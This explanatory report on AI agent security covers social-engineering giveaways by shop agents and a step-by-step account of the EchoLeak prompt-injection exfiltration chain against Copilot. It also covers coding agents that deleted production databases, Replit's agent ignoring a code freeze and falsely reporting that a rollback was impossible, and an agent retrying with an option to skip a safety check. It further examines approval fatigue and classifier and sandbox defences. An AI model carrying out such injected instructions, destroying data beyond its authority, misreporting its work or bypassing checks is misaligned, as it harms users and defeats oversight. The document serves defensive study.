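### Facts and authority that users invent

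Most of the successful attacks relied on a claim about the world outside the chat. The agent could not check whether a board had met or a compliance rule existed, so it could only judge how convincing the claim looked.

| What the user claimed | What could have settled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Freysa's payment tool accepts incoming money | The tool's code | Freysa paid out the fund |
| A company rule requires the shop to stop charging | A manager contacted outside the chat | Claudius set all prices to zero |
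| The board has suspended the supervising agent | The operator's own records | Both agents made everything free |
| A whole department has voted for one name | A count of the votes | Claudius declared an employee chief executive |
| The customer works for Andon Labs | The account's unique identifier | The agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 |

Claudius asked staff in Anthropic's office to vote on a name for the new chief executive agent. An employee said that his entire part of the organisation backed a colleague's suggestion, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused the name with the job and announced that the colleague, Mihir, had won the post. The people overseeing the project had to give the job back to the agent, Seymour.

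The MacBook case shows that an agent's ability to detect impostors depends on the software that supplies its information. Andon Labs' connection to Slack passed on only each user's display name, so when some users created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's, the agent could not tell the two apart. A more intelligent model would have had the same problem. The users still got no MacBooks, because a human had to complete every purchase and nobody placed the order. Human review also stopped an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which an agent asked to license algorithms for a customer who had pretended to have a budget of $1 million.

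An agent can partly protect itself by refusing to act on claims it cannot confirm. But honest customers often make such claims too, such as that a drink was warm or that the machine charged them twice. An agent that rejected them all would be safe but nearly useless for customer service. A shop that wants to be generous about warm drinks but strict about board resolutions must decide in advance which claims can change a price and who must confirm them.

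### What failed attempts teach

An attacker loses little when an agent refuses and can learn which approach to drop. When the newsroom's second version resisted ordinary haggling, Long stopped arguing about prices and challenged the authority of the supervisor agent that controlled them. She knew which agent to remove because the supervisor was part of the experiment, and she named people from the Slack channel as her board members.

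Stern writes that the reporters also formed small groups to try to outsmart the agent. In a shared channel, everyone can see which approach has worked. Barry asked for permanently free goods after Claudius had agreed to a free afternoon. That concession may have made his demand easier to grant, though nobody tested this.

Repeated attempts would improve an attacker's chances even if he learned nothing, and these attackers did learn. The agents didn't benefit from repetition in the same way. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of the first phase, and Claudius repeated mistakes that customers had explained to it.

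### Old models and invited attackers

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, disagrees with Stern's description of the newsroom trial as a disaster. He told her earlier models would have done far worse and each failure gave his team something to fix. He also said the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic provides to its users. Anthropic had not trained a model specifically to run a shop or added new defences against manipulation for the second phase. All the models in these trials have since had successors.

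The settings were also unusual. Freysa was a contest with a prize for whoever broke it, and Anthropic chose the newsroom because it wanted an adversarial test. The trials therefore cannot show how often a support agent would give money away in normal use. They are better evidence of what persistent people can achieve, and thieves would have a stronger motive than the reporters, who had only snacks and amusement to gain.

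Anthropic's own shop improved in its second phase, when weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts forcing Claudius to follow procedures among its most effective changes. When a customer requested a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. Prices went up and promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. A new tool also let Claudius collect payment before ordering.

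These gains were mainly in dealings with honest customers. Anthropic writes that Claudius became much better at "good-faith business interactions", but hostile testers could still easily exploit it. The fall in discounts is hard to interpret, because Anthropic credits it partly to better instructions and partly to employees losing interest in asking. The newsroom brought in new attackers, who got everything free from the second version too. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the forged minutes, which suggests that better models will make such attacks harder. The stock was still lost, however, because the agents could change their minds after recognising the forgery.

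Andon Labs has since given its agents larger businesses to run. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, a shop where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices. No first-hand account of a comparable giveaway there appears to have been published. Luna hired two full-time workers, but according to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone.

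## Attacks hidden in content: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The people who emptied Freysa's fund and Claudius's fridge could talk to the agent they were attacking. An attacker without that access can put text where an agent will read it and wait for somebody else to use the agent. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. In June 2025 Aim Security, a start-up that studies attacks on AI systems, disclosed that an attacker could extract confidential data through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

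### Emails, web pages and payment references

Indirect injection, like the command hidden in the job applicant's CV, can arrive in anything the model reads. Microsoft (2025) lists web pages, emails, shared documents and the results of tool calls, as well as images and recordings if the model accepts them. An attacker can hide the instructions from human readers, for instance as white text on a white background, but visible instructions in a plain text file also work. Microsoft says indirect injection is one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

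The text may also sit in a field that nobody thinks of as a document. Blue41, a security company, tested the AI assistant of bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a two-cent transfer with instructions in its payment reference. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the reference and displayed a false request to log in again, inside the bank's own app. bunq's injection filters missed the attack because it looked like ordinary transaction data. Blue41 and the bank then checked together that the repairs worked. This is a vendor's account of its own work, so it calls for some caution, though Blue41 would be taking a large risk by inventing a flaw in a bank it names.

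### How Aim's email reached the model

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches her mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and puts them into the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can use Copilot, but an outsider can get text into the model's context by sending one of them an email.

Microsoft had placed a classifier, a program trained to recognise and block injections, in front of the model. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that Aim got past it by writing the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, but more examples would only partly help. Office email is full of requests to find, compile and forward things, so a classifier that blocked them all would block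 much of the mail employees want Copilot to read.

Copilot also had to select the email from everything else in the mailbox. Retrieval software typically splits long documents into pieces and picks those closest in meaning to the question. Aim therefore sent a long email that touched on many ordinary office subjects, so that many different questions would each match some part of it. Microsoft had not published how Copilot's search works, so Aim was partly guessing, but in its tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

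Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though she did have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background. If so, she wouldn't have had to use Copilot either. But Ravia, in a more technical description, writes that the email enters the context only when a question retrieves it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in the academic case study *EchoLeak*, also assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally.

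### Private data in the same context

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the model's context contained both an outsider's text and the company's internal documents. In the email, Aim had instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in that context. Nothing in the system stopped the outsider's text from determining what the model did with the company's data.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". Copilot was a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, because it read the files with the employee's authority and used them for an attacker who had none. The access controls on the files worked, since Copilot fetched only what the employee was allowed to see.

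According to Ravia, the attack chain could leak anything in the model's context, which meant the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched for the conversation, and details such as the user's name and employer. The attacker could not simply copy the whole company archive at once. Cybersecurity Dive describes the exposure more broadly, as potentially everything Copilot could access. Both descriptions can be true over time, because an employee who asks Copilot enough questions will eventually bring much of her material into one conversation or another.

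### An image as the way out

Copilot could not send email on its own, so Aim used the answer on the employee's screen to get information out. Aim's email made the model include a link to Aim's server in that answer, with the stolen information written into the web address. A server that receives a request for such an address can record all of it.

Microsoft had anticipated this and removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a markup language that offers several ways to write a link. The software removed links written the usual way but missed those written in a less common way. The employee still had to click the link, but the same gap existed for images, which a browser loads without a click.

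The remaining defence was Copilot's content security policy, a list, enforced by the browser, of the sites from which a page may load material. Aim's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked the image. But the list included Microsoft's own SharePoint and Teams, and both had a service that would fetch any address on request. The SharePoint service worked only after the employee accepted an invitation, so the attack used the Teams service, which needed no action from the employee. The browser requested the image through Teams, Teams sent the request on to Aim's server, and the data arrived with it. A further instruction kept Copilot from citing the email as a source.

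The browser followed the policy because it contacted only an approved site. Microsoft had approved sites based on who owned them, but had not ruled out that one of them would forward a request to an unapproved site.

David C advises assuming that an attacker controls the agent's tools. Listing Copilot's tools with this in mind would not have exposed the leak, because the data was sent out of the company by the user's browser when it loaded an image, not by any of those tools. Human approval would not have helped either. Microsoft requires users to send the emails that Copilot drafts in Outlook themselves, but it doesn't ask them to approve the display of an answer.

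### Five months to a fix

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, after studying Copilot for about three months. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. He said the five months Microsoft took was very long for this kind of repair, and explained that the company had to find the right teams and teach them about a new type of vulnerability. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

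Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. But Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which suggests that another configuration might have protected them.

Microsoft's statement to Goldman mentions updated products and additional layers of defence but doesn't describe the change. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from content arriving from outside. This makes a known attack route harder to use. They also write that Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot in some situations. Excluding these messages keeps the attacker's text away from the model, but Copilot's answers then ignore what customers and suppliers have written.

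Neither measure makes the model better at telling whose instructions to follow. That seems to matter, because Copilot had similar flaws before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one found in February 2024, in which an email made the assistant search the inbox and hide the results in a link that the user had to click. Microsoft fixed it that July. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another attack chain, SearchLeak, which could steal emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. According to ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, a Microsoft service again relayed the data past the content security policy. Microsoft lists SearchLeak as fully mitigated.

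Microsoft writes that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and blocks the whole class. If ThreatCluster's summary is right, Microsoft had not found every relay a year after EchoLeak. This record supports Microsoft's own advice that developers design systems expecting some attacks to succeed.

### No known victims

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. But nobody has reported that a criminal used it. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers, and Aim knew of no victims. When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, they mean that researchers made it work against a product on sale.

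Microsoft runs the service and can examine its own records, so its statement is some evidence. But the company also has an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't check what it says.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) recognised a familiar pattern in EchoLeak on the day it was disclosed, and described the pattern in full five days later in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. In this pattern, an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison lists 17 findings of this type since April 2023, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others.

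If the trifecta describes EchoLeak correctly, taking away any one element should stop the theft.

| Element removed from Copilot | What Aim's email could still achieve | What the company would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content: no outside email in the context | Nothing, because the model never reads it | Answers that draw on mail from customers and suppliers |
| Private data: no internal files, mail or chats in the context | A request to Aim's server that contains nothing confidential | Nearly everything for which companies buy Copilot |
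| A way out: no link or image that contacts an outside server | A distorted answer on the employee's screen | Outside links and pictures in answers |

All three removals work, but some take far more away from users than others. Willison observes that vendors usually block the route by which data leaves, and the table shows that users lose least this way. Keeping out untrusted content is hard because employees save attachments and paste outside text into internal documents, so software would have to track where each passage came from. Companies can withhold some private data. Microsoft lets them label sensitive files and bar Copilot from summarising them, which protects those files but leaves the rest exposed.

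*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) tested the same idea by giving an agent a made-up secret and having it read web pages with hidden instructions to send the secret away. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do. A fixed list of permitted destinations reduced leaks to zero. Splitting the agent in two, so that the model reading the page never had the secret, also reduced leaks to zero, and the split agent had 90 percent utility on its ordinary work. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret failed whenever the model encoded the secret in a way the filter didn't cover.

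A fixed list of destinations protects data only if none of them forwards it, so Rahman and Kim's result of zero leaks with such a list doesn't rule out an attack like EchoLeak. They counted a message as a leak only if it went to a host other than the trusted one. They would have counted a message sent to a relay on the trusted host, like the one in Teams, as safe.

Even a complete list may leave a narrow gap. Microsoft points out that if an attacker can observe some effect of a tool call, an injected instruction can reveal one bit of information through whether the model calls the tool.

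Some users assemble the trifecta themselves. Many applications support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools from different suppliers to one model. A tool that reads public web pages may be harmless alone, and so may one that reads private files, but a user who connects both to an agent that can also publish gives it all three elements. Willison's example is GitHub's official set of tools, which could read problem reports filed by strangers, read private code and publish changes. Suppliers can't fix a combination they don't know about, so Willison advises users to avoid combining all three elements.

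### Harm without stolen data

The trifecta describes theft of information. An agent can also do damage by deleting a file or paying an invoice, and the attacker then needs no private data or return channel. In the online shop, an instruction in the delivery notes that triggers a refund costs money even if the agent never reveals a customer's address. In Microsoft's two examples of such unintended actions, an assistant that sends messages could mail phishing links to the user's colleagues under her name, and one that runs commands could execute an attacker's commands with her permissions.

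Other writers have widened the third element to cover this. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, draws on a Microsoft analysis of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. There the third element is the ability to communicate with outside services and act on them, which includes installing software and changing settings. An injected instruction could survive a restart by altering the files where OpenClaw stores its memory.

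Meta proposed a broader rule for developers, the Agents Rule of Two, which Willison quotes in his post *New prompt injection papers*. Under the rule, until there is a reliable way to detect injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or an account balance. A shop agent that reads delivery notes, has access to the payment system and can issue refunds in the same session would break the rule because it has all three properties.

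The rule still permits an agent to read strangers' text and change things, as long as nothing sensitive is involved. In a note added to his post in November 2025, Willison objected that this combination can do harm on its own. For example, an agent that tidies a public wiki holds no secrets, but a hidden instruction could make it delete the pages. Willison conceded that an exception for this combination would make the rule less simple.

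The bunq test is harder to classify because, although the assistant had private data and read a stranger's text, the testers didn't need it to send anything out. It displayed a false login request to the customer, who would have handed over his details himself. Blocking every outgoing connection from the assistant would not have stopped the message from appearing. Blue41's suggestions included restricting links and withholding the payment reference from the model whenever a question could be answered without it.

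Hidden instructions can also do damage through an assistant's advice. Microsoft warns that "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites can plant an instruction that biases what an assistant recommends later. In its fictitious example, a finance director clicks such a button and, weeks later, commits millions to a supplier on the assistant's recommendation.

### Demonstrations and crime

Most of the evidence for indirect injection comes from people who were trying to get the vulnerabilities fixed. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that resembled EchoLeak, a crafted email made the agent search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside address. The researchers reported it in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* treats it as a demonstration without known victims. SearchLeak was also a proof of concept, and Blue41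 tested bunq's assistant under controlled conditions. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four more demonstrations in about ten days of July 2026. In one, a browser extension forged a mouse click to make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, which required no hidden text.

Criminals have started hiding instructions for AI agents on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two such campaigns, which the security company Zscaler found and described in July 2026. The attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would come across their pages, and put the instructions in parts of the pages that people don't see. On one site, which posed as the documentation of a software library, they told coding agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence key, payable to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet.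 On the other, which imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, they instructed agents to treat the site as genuine.

Zscaler then sent its own agent to the pages in an isolated test environment, running it on 26 different models. Four of them made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the false DeBank site legitimate, but only when they had no reference to the real one. These results depend on Zscaler's agent and choice of models, so they don't show what share of visiting agents lose money.

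A low success rate may be enough for the attackers. The page costs them little to keep online, and a $3 payment falls well below a spending limit like the $80 one in the newsroom trial. The same site also tried to cheat human developers, so the hidden instructions may have been a small addition to an ordinary scam.

Mascellino names no victims and reports no financial losses. The Zscaler campaigns therefore show that criminals have tried indirect injection against whatever agents happen to encounter it, but not whether they have made money from it. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for it, which suggests growing interest but is not evidence of losses. The Instagram thefts, in which the thieves simply asked the assistant for what they wanted, did far more documented damage.

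The lack of named victims is less reassuring here than it would be for burglary or ransomware. In ShadowLeak, the request left from the AI provider's servers without passing through the user's browser or the employer's network, so the employer's monitoring could not have recorded it. A company whose data was stolen this way might find out only from its AI provider, or when the data appeared elsewhere.

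## Coding agents: a deleted database, approval prompts and sandboxes

Agents can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking them. The best-documented cases involve coding agents, which write programs and run commands for a developer. These agents often have passwords and access tokens for live systems, so one mistaken command can delete a company's records as completely as an intruder could.

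### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit runs a service in which customers describe an application in ordinary language and an agent writes, tests and publishes it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for the business community he had founded. His company, SaaStr, writes that after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's production (live) database. The database held real records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

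Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody alters the program, and told the agent to change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. Replit's software could not enforce a freeze, so the warnings were only text in the model's context, like the instruction never to release Freysa's prize fund. The agent disregarded them although nobody was urging it to, whereas players had argued against Freysa's instruction for a week.

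The agent could delete the records because it had direct access to them. The app used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not expected. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its queries returned nothing and then ran destructive commands, but its reason for running them is unknown. A developer who finds a test database empty may sensibly wipe and rebuild it, but on a shared database the same commands erase the live data.

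Afterwards the agent reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The agent also attributed the deletion to "a catastrophic error in judgment", but this explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, since its account of the backups was false. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation.

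### Two databases instead of one

In a 20 July post reproduced by NDTV, Masad wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit had already begun giving each app separate development and production databases. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the change was in beta testing and should reach all users within weeks.

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now create and alter tables in the development database but can read the production database only through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes. When the owner publishes a new version, Replit flags changes in table structure that could remove data, lets the owner test the app on a copy, and waits for approval before applying any structural changes to the production database.

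The eleven warnings not to delete anything depended on the model obeying them, whereas the read replica cannot carry out a deletion. The separation therefore works whether the model has made a mistake or an attacker has manipulated it.

A bug could still erase live records, because the agent writes the application's code and the published application can write to the live database. The replica also doesn't keep data secret. An agent that reads customers' records and strangers' text in the same session has two of the three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. Some older apps may lack the protection, since Replit's page still has instructions for recognising an app whose development and live versions share a database.

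Separation also fails if the agent holds a credential that works on both sides. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an error that should have stayed within staging, a test copy of the live system. PocketOS's founder blamed an access token with broad permissions, which let the agent reach the live system. He also blamed the hosting company, Railway, for storing the backups on the same volume as the live data and deleting both without confirmation.

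Abdelwahab's post for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the command, a single web request with a token and the volume's identifier. PocketOS got its data back. Railway had given customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it on its website, but no time if they made it through its programming interface. Tom's Hardware reports that the 48-hour period now applies to both.

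### A platform deleted while its owner watched

Alexey Grigorev runs online courses on data engineering. On 26 February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the platform that hosted the courses, including two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and takes the blame.

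The platform ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it manages.

1. Grigorev began deploying a second website from a new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing platform and started to create everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
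3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform.
4. The agent announced that it would have Terraform destroy the resources, which would be cleaner than deleting them one by one. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it continue.
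5. Terraform destroyed everything on the list, including the database and its automatic backups.

AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get help quickly, he had bought a support plan that adds about 10 percent to his bill.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the live platform was in danger only after the old state file was restored. Neither Grigorev nor the agent checked what the file listed before Terraform acted on it.

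Conditions for human supervision are rarely this good. Grigorev knew the system, was watching the agent and had already caught one error that evening. But his judgement was not always better than the agent's. The agent had advised him to keep the two websites' infrastructure separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### The same task five times

These incidents don't show how often agents fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from airline customers, such as refunds and cancellations. The team used the 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier researchers had verified.

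The team ran each task five times, because an average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or at random. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, so it means little without the success rate. It is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five attempts.

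Consistency matters when nobody is there to pick the best of several attempts. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each independent run will almost certainly succeed at least once in five runs, but it will succeed in all five only 59 percent of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in every model, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many gave different results when the team reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The team also asked the agents after each task how confident they were. Newer models' average confidence matched their success rate more closely, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, which an agent must do to ask for help at the right moment.

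The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness (stable results when conditions change) and predictability (confidence that matches results). Over 24 months of releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, and it lagged behind accuracy.

The team scores safety separately, as 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation], where a violation means breaking a rule such as checking the customer's identity. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The team kept safety out of the overall average because the average would hide rare disasters. The safety score can nearly hide them too, since an agent that broke a rule in 1 percent of tasks, with the worst possible severity each time, would still score 0.99.

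These results cover two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and a language model judged the violations. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The tests included no deliberate attacks, so the scores apply only to ordinary use.

### People who click "approve"

If an agent can't reliably tell when it is about to make a mistake, a person can check each command before it runs. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

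Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it.

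Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Each prompt interrupts other work, and after dozens of harmless requests people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

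The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the result to promote an alternative to human approval. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still let more than half through.

People seem to pay more attention when approval prompts are less frequent and cover bigger decisions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected many for being badly designed rather than dangerous, but they had read the plans.

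An attacker can also make repeated attempts, which help against any human reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes, just as they do against a model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a fully compromised agent whose only barrier was a human reviewer, assumed to catch 90 percent of harmful requests and never tire. The agent still got a severe action approved in 92.6 percent of runs, and in all of them once the simulation included fatigue. These rates depend on the assumed reviewer and were not measured on real people.

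Aljumaily and colleagues restored a limit with an approval budget, under which software refuses every request after a fixed number. In their simulation, requiring approval for the most severe actions added nothing when strict rules in code already blocked them. Human review did help with less severe actions that the rules permitted, such as writing a report that might contain false statements.

### A classifier in place of the person

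Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow a command. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans. Actions that only read data, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review. For other actions, a language model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews it again, reasoning step by step.

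The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because injected instructions would arrive in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

Anthropic measured two kinds of error, harmless actions that the classifier blocked and dangerous ones that it let through.

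| Test set | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' normal work | Wrong blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its authority | Wrong passes | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | Wrong passes | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower examination removes most false alarms but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepts this because developers would not tolerate constant interruptions. The 17 percent represents only about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

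In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Grigorev's case poses the same difficulty, because he had asked the agent to delete duplicates and the destroy command looked like a way to do that. Auto mode might have blocked the command as destructive. But a classifier that sees no tool results could hardly have detected that the state file now listed the live platform.

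In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. Testers had approved 800 of those. They rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the ones it blocked. Combining the two barriers would therefore add little protection over auto mode alone. The commands that fool its classifier seem to be harder for people to catch too.

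Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterwards.

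Willison (2026) reported on 27 August that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that defeated auto mode, less than two weeks after it became the default. Willison had earlier accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but noted that it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6 percent unless such reviews are rare and careful, and nobody has published a catch rate for rare, careful reviews. Auto mode falls back on manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This limit stops an agent from retrying indefinitely, but the decision then goes to the human reviewer, who did worse in the study.

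### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox restricts an agent to certain folders and network addresses. The operating system, or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one), blocks access to everything else. If the agent tries to delete the developer's family photos, the command fails because the photos are outside the sandbox. This check is deterministic because it doesn't depend on judging whether a command is dangerous.

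Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability and any task that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Coding agents often need the network, for example to download software libraries.

A sandbox also doesn't prevent damage inside it. The agent can delete the project it is working on or add harmful code that the developer may later run elsewhere. Credentials inside the sandbox matter even more, because the agent can use them to do damage outside it. A perfect sandbox would have protected Grigorev's computer, but the destroy command would still have reached AWS over a permitted connection with a valid credential. The PocketOS deletion also needed only one request to the hosting company.

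An open network connection also puts other people at risk. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave agents internet access for an evaluation of their hacking skills and switched off the developers' safety filters. Willison quotes the institute's finding of 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts, with some of the action aimed at real people and organisations. The institute knows of no actual harm. It had deliberately given the agents the connection, so they did not escape from a sandbox.

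The boundary can also fail. Willison wrote in August 2026 that leading models had proved "astonishingly effective" at finding ways through firewalls. He still agrees with Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their outgoing connections and monitor them. Rehberger also advises keeping home folders, login keys and cloud credentials out of the agent's reach.

### Accidents and attackers

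A barrier that stops nine out of ten dangerous commands prevents most accidents, but it is weaker against an attacker, who searches for the command it misses. Human approval and classifiers therefore work mainly against accidents. Sandboxes and separate production credentials work against both accidents and attacks, because they take away the agent's ability to do the damage.

Some protections built into ordinary software also stop only accidents. Grigorev switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but he notes that an explicit command can switch it off. An attacker who controls an agent with permission to run that command would run it. An agent might do so even without an attacker. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that failed a safety check during a deployment and retried with an option to skip the check. Deletion protection also works against attackers if the agent's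 credential cannot change the setting.

| Barrier | Against accidents | Against attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, such as a code freeze | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Human approval of every command | Weak, and weaker as the session goes on | Repeated requests wear it down |
| Classifier | Stops most | Makes attacks harder but sets no limit on the damage |
| Deletion protection that the agent can switch off | Stops many | Little use once the attacker controls the agent |
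| Sandbox with few credentials and restricted network access | Protects what is outside it | The same, as long as the boundary holds |
| No write access to production | Protects live data from the agent's commands | The same, but data the agent can read may still leak |

Some work requires changes to a live system, so either the agent's credentials must allow them or a person must make them. Grigorev now makes them himself. The agent may no longer execute Terraform commands or write files, so he reads each plan and runs every command, including deletions. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and software restores one every night to check that it works. He has lost some of the convenience of using a coding agent, but he now has a chance to catch a mistaken plan before it runs.

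## The arguments that a model cannot be made immune

A sandbox limits what a bad command can do, but it would be better if the model never issued the command. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers found a complete fix. Several researchers have tried to prove that no such fix is possible for language models, but their proofs establish less than the titles of their papers suggest. A simpler argument, about claims that nobody can check, applies to every model and also to people.

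### Why SQL injection has a cure

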